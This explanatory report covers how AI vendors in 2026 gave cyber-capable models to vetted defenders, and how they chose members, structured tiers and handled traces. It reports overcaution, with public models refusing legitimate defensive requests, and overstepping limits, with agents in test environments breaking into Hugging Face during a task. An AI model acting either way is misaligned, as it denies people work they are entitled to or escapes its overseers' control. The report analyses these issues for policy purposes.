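# Vetted access to powerful cyber-defence AI, and what vendors learn from its use

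## Why vendors give strong cyber models to vetted defenders first

Vetted access means releasing an AI model, or a less restricted version of it, only to people and organisations the vendor has checked and approved. It became common in cybersecurity during 2026. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, opened its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, started Project Glasswing in April. In September, Google gave security defenders first access to its Gemini 4 Argon model.

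Vendors created these programmes because general-purpose models were quickly getting better at hacking. One common measure is the capture-the-flag challenge, in which the player breaks into a practice system and retrieves a hidden piece of text. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27% on such challenges in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% that November. Five months later, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) stated that AI models could outdo all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws.

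### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a software flaw that someone can abuse, such as a missing check that lets a stranger's message crash a server. An exploit is the working code, or the series of steps, that abuses the flaw. A patch is a software change that removes the flaw, and it protects only the people who install it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's developers do not yet know about, so no patch exists.

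Flaws can sit in widely used software for many years. Anthropic used Claude Mythos Preview, the unreleased model at the centre of Project Glasswing, to find a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security. The flaw let anyone who could connect to a machine running OpenBSD crash it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was 16 years old and lay in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching the problem. Anthropic says such flaws survive because few people have had the expertise to find them. That scarcity accidentally protected the software, and a model that supplies the expertise cheaply removes the protection.

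Removing offensive skills from an AI model takes them away from defenders as well as attackers, since both look for flaws in the same way. They read the code, guess where one of its assumptions might fail, and test the guess by running an input designed to break that assumption. Their work differs only afterwards, when the defender reports the flaw or writes a patch and the attacker targets someone else's computer. Defenders also routinely write exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how much damage it could do. If the exploit fails after the patch, the patch has probably worked. Companies have long hired penetration testers to break into their systems for these reasons. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (February 2026) contrasts this practice with that of AI developers, most of whom, according to the paper, had avoided offensive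 skills altogether. Vendors spent the rest of the year moving in the direction it recommends.

### One request, two purposes

Suppose a model receives this message: "A public notice says the login page of our booking software has a flaw. Can you confirm that our copy has it?" The administrator of a small clinic might send it to decide whether to take the page offline tonight. An intruder who has got hold of the clinic's software might send exactly the same words. The message doesn't show who owns the server or what the sender will do if the answer is yes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) makes the same point with a shorter request, "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could be the start of a repair or a break-in.

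Vendors of general models rely on two kinds of safeguard, refusals and safety classifiers. A refusal is a decision by the model, or by a safeguard around it, not to carry out a request. A safety classifier is a separate automated system that labels prompts or responses as possibly harmful so that the vendor can block or review them. Both work mainly from the text of the exchange, which doesn't reliably show whether the user is an administrator or an intruder. Strict settings therefore block administrators' legitimate requests, and loosening them lets the model help intruders.

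In practice, vendors have leaned towards strictness. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak cybersecurity research program* (2026), the filters on OpenAI's commercial models block most cybersecurity prompts.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how vetting can change a model's response to an identically worded request. The request was to build a working demonstration of a published flaw in a web framework, so that a team could check its fix. On an ordinary account, GPT-5.5's safeguards flagged the request, or the model declined and offered substitutes such as a tool to detect affected versions. On a vetted account, the same model wrote the demonstration, with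 instructions for running it. The example isolates the effect of vetting, but OpenAI chose it to promote its programme, so it doesn't show how often vetting determines the response.

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) states that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. Vetting therefore lets vendors consider who is making a request as well as what it asks for. This helps a good deal with legitimate users, such as a clinic's administrator, but much less if an approved person turns dishonest or a thief takes over an approved account. Vendors therefore combine vetting with account security and monitoring.

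### The head-start argument

Vendors have reason to check their users because requests can be ambiguous. They give a separate reason for granting defenders access first, arguing that defenders need a head start on attackers.

OpenAI and Anthropic both expect strong cyber capability to spread whatever any one company does. In February, OpenAI predicted that many capable models from different providers would soon be widely available, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. Anthropic made the same prediction in April and added that the capability might reach developers who had no commitment to deploying it safely. If they are right, old, undiscovered software flaws will become more dangerous as attackers gain access to these models. Defenders who get access first can find and patch flaws before then, so that attackers cannot use them against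 updated machines.

Defenders need the head start mostly for repairs. Once a model has found a flaw, a person or another system has to confirm it, maintainers have to write and test a patch, and users have to install it. When Anthropic announced Glasswing, it already knew of thousands of zero-days but described only a few in detail, because many of the others still had no fix. By August, OpenAI had said in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that it wanted to equip trusted defenders before attackers used offensive AI at scale.

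The head start that vetted defenders get over a rival vendor's customers can be very short. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 later that month. On 7 May, Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported tests in which GPT-5.5 nearly matched Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs, with Mythos narrowly ahead in one major test. So Anthropic's partners had a lead of about a month over OpenAI's customers.

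GPT-5.5's public release weakens the argument less than it might seem, because the public model has safeguards. Defenders lose their head start when attackers get comparable capability without effective safeguards, either from an open-weight model or by defeating a closed model's protections. A product's launch date doesn't show when that will happen. Refusals and classifiers on public models may well lengthen the head start, which gives vendors a reason to keep them strict for unvetted users.

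Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* reported in April that some security experts consider many AI-found vulnerabilities neither new nor easy to exploit. If they are right, a head start for defenders improves safety less than the vendors suggest, but the models are also less dangerous in the wrong hands, which weakens the case for restricting them. Anthropic's best examples do meet the objection. In the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, Mythos Preview combined several flaws to get from an ordinary user account to complete control of the machine. But a few striking cases are weak evidence about the typical flaw among the thousands found, and both companies arguing for a head start for defenders also sell the models.

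### Three ways to release a strong model

A vendor with such a model can open it to all, withhold it, or release it to vetted users.

Releasing a strong cyber model to everyone reaches every defender, including small ones who would never apply to a special programme, but it also reaches every attacker on the same day. Vendors reduce this risk by adding safeguards to the public version. Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened Claude Fable 5 to general users on 9 June, having at first considered its Mythos model too dangerous to release. *Behold Mythos!*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists safety classifiers only for Fable 5; Mythos 5 went to selected partners without them. Anthropic has kept this arrangement. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the newer pair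 as one underlying model, with Fable open to everyone because it has cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Such safeguards can hinder defenders who stay on the public version, since OpenAI concedes that its own can block legitimate work.

Withholding a model keeps it from attackers for as long as the vendor can keep it secure. But a withheld model can help repair only the software the vendor chooses to examine, while competitors go on releasing their own models. In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in its next model, GPT-6 Astra, and delayed it. Critical is the top rating in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's internal rules for grading dangerous abilities. OpenAI launched Astra in September with that rating (Riley, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, 2026).

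Vetted release tries to keep most of the defensive benefit while giving few attackers access. But the vendor has to decide who counts as a defender, the checks take time, and access could leak through any approved account. Defenders who aren't approved have to use the public models. Glasswing began with eleven outside partners, most of them very large companies, and over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. A week later, OpenAI's Fouad Matin objected that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in security, Axios reported.

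The remark reflects a disagreement mainly about how many people to admit, rather than one of principle. OpenAI also limited its most permissive models to vetted users at first. It aimed to admit many more people to less permissive levels through identity checks that it could partly automate, and later in 2026 it counted 2,000 approved organisations. A wider programme excludes fewer honest defenders but is more likely to admit a dishonest one. No one has published an argument that establishes the right size, which depends on how good the checks are and how soon attackers would have had the capability anyway.

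### The releases of 2026

Several of the releases below involve a cyber-specialised model, which the vendor has trained further for security work and to comply with requests that its general model refuses. Riley counts four of these from OpenAI in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, which announced the fourth, adds the aim of keeping the model within the scope that a researcher has set. Kovacs (2026), in *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders*, described a different approach, in which Google released a new general model first to trusted defenders in its Fairwind Program. Some programmes also have tiers, which are levels of access with their own entry checks, models and safeguards.

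| Date in 2026 | Vendor | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI | Starts Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot |
| 7 April | Anthropic | Announces Project Glasswing, giving Mythos Preview to selected organisations |
| 14 April | OpenAI | Releases GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted defenders |
| 7 May | OpenAI | Previews GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure |
| June | Anthropic | Opens Fable 5 to the public (9 June) and gives Mythos 5 to selected partners |
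| 10 August | OpenAI | Adds the Blue and Red tiers to its Daybreak programme and releases GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| Late September | Google | Gives Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first |
| 6 October | Anthropic | Moves Glasswing members into a three-tier Cyber Verification Program |
| 5 November | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Cyber, at first to selected Daybreak Red customers |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Releases Mythos 5.2 to vetted organisations and Fable 5.2 to everyone |

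### Why both sides care about the records

A vendor knows who is using a model once it has approved the customer, but it needs records to learn what the customer does with it. A trace is the record of one use. It contains the prompts, the responses and, where the model works as an agent that operates other software, its tool calls and their results. Telemetry is any data about use that flows back to the vendor, from full traces to simple counts and labels. Under zero data retention (ZDR), the vendor commits not to keep an eligible customer's prompts and responses after processing them, with stated exceptions. Custody refers to who physically holds a trace, who holds the keys to it, and who may read it, and these may be different parties.

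Vendors want traces partly to catch misuse. Forty requests in a row to confirm a flaw are less ambiguous than a single one, particularly if they move from the clinic's server to those of nine unrelated companies. OpenAI classes zero data retention among "no-visibility uses" and warned in April that it might limit access to its permissive models for such uses, especially when customers reach the models through another company's platform.

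The other purpose is to correct the model. Vendors can learn about some faults without traces because customers complain. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to refuse less after researchers reported persistent refusals from the previous version. It is harder for vendors to find out when a model does too much. Riley recounts that in July, agents in OpenAI's own test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while pursuing a task OpenAI had assigned. A customer might never notice a break-in like that, and one who did would struggle to explain it without the sequence of tool calls that led to it.

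For a security team, though, records of those tool calls are among its most sensitive files. The trace of a successful search for flaws contains private source code, the exact location of an unpatched flaw and, often, a working exploit. A penetration tester's traces also describe a client's network, which the tester may have no right to share. Anthropic is just as cautious with its own discoveries. For many unpatched flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the details that lets the company prove later what it knew without disclosing it now. A vendor that stored full traces from hundreds of security teams would hold a collection of attacks on unpatched software, and anyone who stole it would gain much of what the head start was supposed to deny to attackers.

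Neither vendors nor customers can simply give way on data retention, and the current terms already reflect some compromise. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* makes 30-day data retention the default for Mythos models, but it also announces a system that will run automated monitoring on records in the customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is available, eligible customers in the Cyber Verification Program who already have zero data retention can keep it for Mythos 5.2.

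## How organisations are chosen

### What makes a good candidate

In 2025, the year before these programmes opened, policy researchers worked out a theory of who should get powerful cyber models. They called it differential access, meaning that a developer shapes access to a model so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The developer picks one of three approaches, mainly according to how dangerous the model is:

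- **Promote Access** suits low-risk models. The developer opens the model to everyone, or goes further and encourages defenders to adopt it, for instance with subsidies.
- **Manage Access** suits models of medium or higher risk. The developer checks its users and gives more capability to those it trusts more.
- **Deny by Default** suits the most dangerous models, such as one that would give a small criminal group the abilities of a state. The developer admits a few defenders and watches them closely, or runs the model on their behalf.

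Even the strictest approach normally gives some defenders access. The researchers argue that attackers may steal a model or build their own, and that defenders without access would then face it unprepared.

The researchers suggest judging how dangerous a model is on a scale from the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs from 0 (no cyber skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-funded state). A model can be better at some kinds of task than others, so its highest score sets its overall level. For example, a model that works like an apprentice at one kind of task (level 2) and like a moderately funded state team at another (level 5) counts as a 5.

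The developer then has to choose the defenders, and under the theory it weighs their maturity and criticality. Maturity means how well an organisation protects itself, and whether it has the staff and systems to put an AI tool to use. Criticality means how much others depend on it. A water company may be highly critical but have only one overworked IT manager, while a university security lab may be very mature although few others depend on it.

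Before ranking candidates, the developer requires each to have reasonable security, no history of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations, a way of overseeing how staff use the model, and a record of dealing with incidents. Audits, security certificates and references from peers can serve as evidence. The researchers would also look at an organisation's location and ownership, in case a hostile government could reach the model through it.

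Two groups would get priority for access. The first is "keystone defenders", such as the makers of operating systems, which are both critical and mature. The second is organisations that are critical but immature, including many energy and water operators, which need help before they can use a strong model safely. Independent researchers and similar "force multipliers" would come next, because their discoveries help other people. This group is large and hard to oversee, so it would be among the first to lose access if a new model were much more dangerous than the last.

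The researchers' sample scheme for Manage Access has three tiers:

| Tier | Who gets it | Why | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Makers of operating systems, major software suppliers, security vendors | They can use the model well and guard it, and an attack on them would do great harm | Use the full model with minimal safeguards, even to automate a whole attack |
| 2 | Smaller security vendors, start-ups, independent researchers | They are harder to vet in large numbers and often less secure, and an attack on them would do less harm | Write an exploit to prove a flaw is real, but not plan an attack on a named target |
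| 3 | Everyone else | No reason given | Use the model with its ordinary safeguards |

A critical supplier is the best candidate for access because its fixes reach all the customers who install them. Windows runs on more than 1.4 billion devices, so one patch from Microsoft can protect many people who have never heard of the flaw. But attackers can also use a supplier's updates to reach its customers. In the SolarWinds compromise, intruders hid malicious code in a routine update to the company's IT management software, and the update reached about 18,000 organisations.

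Vetted access makes such a supplier an even more attractive target for intruders. They might find an account with a barely restricted model, and a list of flaws that the model has found but the supplier hasn't yet fixed. The theory relies on maturity to contain this danger, since large suppliers are generally good at keeping intruders out. But SolarWinds was also a trusted supplier when it was breached, which is a good reason to check a famous company's security as carefully as any other's.

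### Anthropic's invitations

Anthropic began with something close to Deny by Default, picking the members of Project Glasswing itself. The eleven outside launch partners were the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services; the hardware makers Apple, NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco; the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike; the bank JPMorganChase; and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. Six of them had appeared in the 2025 theory as examples of keystone defenders. Anthropic let the 40-odd other members scan open-source software as well as their own. It set aside up to $100 million in usage credits so that price would not keep members from using the model.

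The next group joined eight weeks later. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic first spent several weeks working with its existing partners, the security industry, open-source maintainers and the US government. Anthropic then extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, looking particularly to industries that the first group had mostly missed, such as power, water, healthcare and communications. Many of the new organisations maintain software that others rely on. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*.

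As one yardstick for its choices, Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This tests criticality, and the security requirements test maturity, so the process follows the theory fairly closely. The yardstick favours organisations with a very wide reach. A power company in a country of five million couldn't meet it by counting its own customers, even if the whole country would lose power without it. However, Anthropic said this only of "most" partners, so there may be exceptions.

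The public knows only some of the members. *BT becomes first UK firm to join Anthropic Project Glasswing* (Hale, 2026) described the telecoms company as the first British firm to join publicly. Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* reported that a small number of Indian organisations had joined without disclosing their names. Secrecy may protect members from attackers looking for approved accounts, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether Anthropic chose well.

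### OpenAI's applications

OpenAI used invitations too, but only for its more permissive models. When it opened Trusted Access for Cyber in February, individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and teams that wanted those models could express interest in an invite-only programme. In April it began letting approved customers ask for higher tiers. The programme is now part of Daybreak, which has a Blue tier for ordinary defensive work and a Red tier for more sensitive work, such as developing exploits.

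Organisations apply to OpenAI through a form, *Request Daybreak Access*. The first question is whether the applicant is a government body or is working directly for one. Applicants must complete the whole form accurately and agree to answer further questions before and after they get access. OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security skills, the defensive work it plans to do, and the account it plans to use.

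OpenAI then reviews the request, weighing the applicant's identity and trustworthiness, the risks, the intended use, and how far the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. Neither a contract nor a purchase guarantees approval, since a criminal group could otherwise set up a company and buy access. A successful applicant can use the models for its own internal work, through the account named in the approval. Security vendors that want to build the models into products for customers go through a separate partner programme, and OpenAI warns that expressing interest does not guarantee acceptance.

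Individuals must be at least 18, have a paid plan, secure their account and verify their identity. They can apply only for Blue, although OpenAI says a few individuals have Red access as an exception.

In April, OpenAI said it wanted "clear, objective criteria" to avoid deciding arbitrarily who gets access. Its published criteria only partly achieve this. A reviewer can check a passport or a company registration, but has to rely largely on the applicant's own account of its intended use. The reviewer must also judge the wider benefit to cybersecurity, and the criteria have no weights or pass mark to guide that judgement.

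### Applications at Anthropic and Google

By June, Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need advanced cyber tools, which was too many to invite one at a time. Anthropic already had a Cyber Verification Program, which took applications from people who wanted fewer refusals from its less powerful models. In October it divided the programme into three tiers (Defense, Red Team and Specialized) and added Mythos to all of them.

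Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is more specific than OpenAI's pages about evidence. For Defense Access, an organisation verifies its legal identity, describes its security work and attests to certain security controls. For Red Team Access, the evidence depends on the applicant:

- A company's own red team, whose job is to attack its employer's systems with permission, needs proof of a serious security programme, such as a current certificate or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least a year. It also has to show that its members are qualified or have done such work, and confirm that someone with authority approves each test.
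- A security firm can offer a single strong credential, such as a recognised testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw.
- A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its testing services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a recent report, contract or client reference.
- A government red team names its lead and approximate size, confirms that each test has approval, and shows evidence of its skill.

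Anthropic prefers evidence that it can check independently, such as an entry in a public registry. A LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough. For Specialized Access, applicants must also show what they can't do with the Red Team tier, and the US government takes part in the review. Glasswing's members moved into this top tier without reapplying for the models current at the time.

Google runs a similar scheme, the Fairwind Program. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a limited pilot of a cyber-specialised model for governments and trusted partners, and Google launched the full programme in September. According to Flynn's *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (2026), the programme had more than 650 partners and gave priority to governments, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. To apply, an organisation contacts the team that handles its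 Google Cloud account. According to Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, the company then checks the organisation's security history and ethical record. Members may give access only to their internal security teams, must track who uses it, and can't share or resell it. Organisations that aren't Google Cloud customers must become customers first, though this doesn't guarantee admission.

### Invitation and application compared

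Invited organisations get access quickly. About 50 already had Mythos Preview when Anthropic announced Glasswing. Everyone else had to wait at least eight weeks for the next round, and a security team that urgently needed the model could not apply for earlier access. Where organisations can apply, they choose when to start the process. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access in two days and on Red Team Access in two weeks, although high demand has made Red Team reviews slower. An applicant that qualifies for a lower tier gets it while Anthropic considers the higher one.

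Taking applications also reaches more organisations than inviting members. Glasswing had about 200 members after its June expansion, whereas OpenAI counted 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces in September. The comparison somewhat overstates OpenAI's lead, because one organisation can have several workspaces and because OpenAI's count includes the Blue tier, which unlocks much less than Glasswing did. Even so, a company would probably have struggled to choose 2,000 members by invitation in seven months.

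Invitations tend to favour large firms because vendors think first of organisations they know. Applications reduce this bias less than one might expect. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up by mid-April. Eight were banks or investment firms, and five were also Glasswing launch partners. The list probably overstates the bias, since OpenAI had good reason to name its best-known customers. But the evidence that vendors ask for can also favour large firms. A large company already has an audit report and staff to handle such requests, while a small one may have to pay for its first audit. Anthropic's separate list for smaller testing firms partly corrects this.

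Nobody is formally rejected under an invitation system, so an organisation that Anthropic left out of Glasswing received no decision it could question and may not have known whether anyone had considered it. Organisations that apply for access do get an answer, and the October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gave general reasons why it might be no: the organisation's main business might not be defence, Anthropic might be unable to confirm who it is, or a government might be able to compel it to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

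These reasons help applicants but provide little accountability. Anthropic's remedy is to let them apply again after seven days, preferably with better evidence, and it reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Vendors also differ in whom they trust. OpenAI openly lists defence and law-enforcement organisations among its approved users, so a police contractor might pass one company's review and fail the other's.

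### An operating-system maker and a two-person project

A company whose operating system runs on a billion computers and two volunteers who maintain a free compression library can be about equally critical candidates for access. If the operating system includes the library, as thousands of other programs do, a serious flaw in the volunteers' code is also a flaw in the company's product.

The company will have little trouble getting access. It belongs in the top tier of the 2025 scheme, and Anthropic invited Apple and Microsoft to Glasswing at the start. If it had to apply, it could have a lawyer complete the form and a security manager gather the evidence.

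The volunteers who maintain open-source software fit the theory badly. They may rank low on one of its measures of criticality, market share and economic impact, because a free library may have no revenue, but they would rank near the top on another, the number of systems that depend on an organisation's software. They score poorly on every measure of maturity because they have no security team and work on their own laptops. They might well have met Glasswing's yardstick of 100 million people and then failed its security requirements. In June, however, Anthropic included maintainers of critical open-source software among its priorities for later rounds.

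The volunteers have a better chance where they can apply for access. Each would have to apply separately for Anthropic's Defense Access, since individual access covers only the person who holds it. Applying takes a government photo ID and a phone camera, and they might hear back in two days. They could also apply for OpenAI's Blue tier. With this access they could check their own code for flaws, which is probably enough for most maintainers. They would have trouble getting a model that develops full exploits, because the higher tiers at both companies are for organisations.

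Open-source maintainers may find money and time harder to get than approval to use the models. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups when it launched Glasswing. According to the Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing*, $2.5 million went to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF through the foundation, and the rest went to the Apache Software Foundation. Anthropic also offers six free months of its Claude Ultra plan to maintainers who meet a threshold such as 200,000 combined downloads a month. The free plan doesn't approve them for anything, but Ultra is one of the plans from which an individual can apply for Defense Access. In September, OpenAI named open-source maintainers among the intended recipients of $1 billion in subsidised access, along with water systems, local governments and community banks.

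A project can also get help without using the model itself. Anthropic's OSS-Scanner searches enrolled open-source projects on Anthropic's own machines and reports what it finds to the maintainers. In *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, describes how the project joined. A maintainer submitted a request at the end of October, the project was soon accepted, and the first automated message arrived on 5 November. Stenberg didn't think Anthropic had officially said which model it used or how often it would scan again. For two volunteers, this is much less work than running a model, though they still have to read the reports and fix the code.

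Small projects bring their own danger. In 2024, someone using the name Jia Tan planted a backdoor (a hidden way in for attackers) in XZ Utils, a compression library found in most versions of Linux. Jia Tan had made useful contributions for more than two years and had become a maintainer. A programme that admitted anyone with a good record on an important project would have admitted Jia Tan. An identity check might have exposed the name as false, which is a good reason to ask even well-known volunteers for a passport.

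### How wide the circle should be

OpenAI's first argument for broad access is fairness. In April it rejected the idea that anyone should "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Broad access also has a practical justification, because attackers can choose any target and many of their victims are organisations that no vendor would think to invite.

A small circle of software makers can't protect these victims from every kind of mistake. Poor configuration played a part in all five attacks on critical infrastructure examined in the 2025 theory, and in three of them the attackers exploited no major software flaw. In 2021, intruders got into Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, through a remote-access system that didn't require a second proof of identity. Preventing that would have required someone to look at the company's own systems, since no patch from an operating-system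 maker would have stopped it.

Five chosen examples can't establish how common such attacks are. They do show that operators need help of their own, but not that they need the most dangerous models. An ordinary public model can explain how to find a login page that lacks a second check, and an operator may need a trained person more than a model that refuses less. OpenAI's practice reflects this, since it admits people widely to Blue but is much more selective about Red.

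The main argument for limiting access to a small group of organisations is that their fixes also protect others who use their software. If the maker of an operating system fixes a flaw, a rural hospital gets the fix with its next update, without having to pass a security review. An AI vendor can also monitor 50 organisations more closely than 50,000. Anthropic also said in June that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release a model like Mythos to everyone.

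Members of a small circle decide which software to examine, and they will naturally start with their own. A compression library, for example, may have to wait until one of them takes an interest in it. Membership also gives some companies an advantage over their competitors. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks both sell security products, and many of their rivals had no access to Mythos Preview in April. The case for a small circle also weakens as other models catch up. Once GPT-5.5 was available, keeping an honest defender out of Glasswing did less to keep the capability from attackers.

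Both arguments are sound, but for different models. Limiting access to a small group makes sense for a new model with few safeguards, especially while nobody else has anything like it. Broad access suits less permissive versions and any capability that attackers could already get elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved towards this arrangement from opposite starting points, with fairly quick applications for lower levels of access and closer review for the highest.

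Vendors can also extend a model's benefits to more organisations without giving them direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk arises when users can instruct the model directly. Anthropic therefore lets business customers run Mythos 5 inside Claude Security, a tool that scans their code and returns a list of flaws with suggested patches. Customers can't ask it to write an exploit. Similarly, OpenAI's partners offer more than 35 products and services that use its Daybreak models.

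Tools that scan code for flaws could be used by a hospital or water company that would never pass a review for access to the model itself. Customers still need vetting, because a list of flaws is also useful to attackers. Anthropic offers the scans for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source project and present it as their own.

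## What each tier unlocks

The benefits of approval depend on the tier, the model, and how the approved version differs from the public one. Refusals can come from the safeguards around a public model or from the model's own training, so a tier that changes only one of them can leave a security team with nearly as many refusals as before.

### Three ways to build a tier

Vendors can relax the classifiers around a general model, train a separate model that refuses less, or offer one underlying model with different safeguards.

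Relaxing the classifiers is the easiest method, and OpenAI uses it for Daybreak Blue. In August, OpenAI wrote that Blue removes the safeguards that screen cybersecurity requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, then its flagship general model. This requires no new training, so OpenAI could offer the change on any model from the day of release. The model also stays as good as the public one at ordinary programming and writing.

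However, even without the outer safeguards, Sol itself still declines some requests, such as one to test attacks on a production system (one in live use). Relaxed classifiers give less protection if a thief takes over an approved account, because the vendor has switched off filters that might have stopped the thief.

Training a separate model deals with the refusals that remain after a vendor relaxes its classifiers. The vendor pays for the training and has to assess the new model's dangers separately, as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Customers may have to rebuild their tools when the vendor retires a model. On 1 February 2027, less than nine months after the preview began, OpenAI will remove the preview version of GPT-5.5-Cyber from its API, the interface that customers' own programs use to access its models.

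A separate model is also particularly dangerous if stolen, because the model itself is built to help with attacks and a thief would have few refusals to bypass.

Anthropic offers one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos, with different safeguards. This is technically similar to OpenAI's approach of relaxing the classifiers on an already public model for approved accounts, since both methods can change a model's safeguards without retraining it. But Anthropic started with a model it considered too dangerous for the public, and added safeguards until it could sell a public version.

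Anthropic's method uses one training run for everybody, and the public gets the new model's general abilities without waiting for a weaker version. But the public version's safety then depends entirely on its safeguards, so anyone who found a reliable way around Fable's safeguards would, in effect, have Mythos.

Vendors can both relax safeguards on general models and add cyber-specialised models, as OpenAI does with Daybreak Red. OpenAI can also make GPT-6 Astra's refusals stricter for users it has flagged as high risk.

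### Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, model by model

OpenAI uses "reduced refusals" to mean that an approved customer meets fewer blocks on a particular model, but still meets some. Its tiers differ mainly in which models this applies to. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship of the GPT-5.6 family of general models, Terra as a cheaper option, and Luna as the fastest and cheapest. Astra, released in September, is more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol.

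This is how OpenAI currently divides the models:

| Model | Standard use | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and other earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
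| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, for existing users only |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

Blue customers get the same safeguards as the general public on Astra and the GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models. When OpenAI introduced Blue in August, the tier covered its flagship model. Blue still covers all its original models, but OpenAI has since released better models that the tier doesn't cover.

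OpenAI's risk ratings suggest a reason. The company rated all three GPT-5.6 models High for cybersecurity, one step below Critical. Sol could find flaws and build pieces of exploits, but it didn't carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach Critical. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), this means that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step.

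The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an outside tester, found a similar jump on its cyber ranges, which are practice networks built for attack. Its hardest range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls than AISI's earlier range and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the two Astra models broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what Astra can do without them.

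The testing firm Irregular also compared the two models in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. On a separate set of ten long scenarios, Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for Sol. The two were much closer on small, single-step tasks, which both did well. Astra's advantage is therefore largely in combining steps, which is also how an attacker turns a single flaw into a complete attack. Loosening Astra's safeguards gives a dishonest customer much more capability than loosening Sol's did.

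Capability doesn't explain every row of the table, though. Terra was the cheaper model in the GPT-5.6 family, yet GPT-6.1 Terra gets reduced refusals only under Red, while GPT-6 Sol remains open to Blue. OpenAI may be giving each new release to its most closely vetted customers first. It says it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue, so the gap may be temporary.

For now, Blue customers have to choose between a stronger model with ordinary safeguards and an older one that refuses less. The stronger model may well be the better choice for reviewing code, since most such requests look harmless. The older model may be more useful for taking apart malware, because the stronger one might refuse. OpenAI suggests GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna to Blue customers who need fewer refusals.

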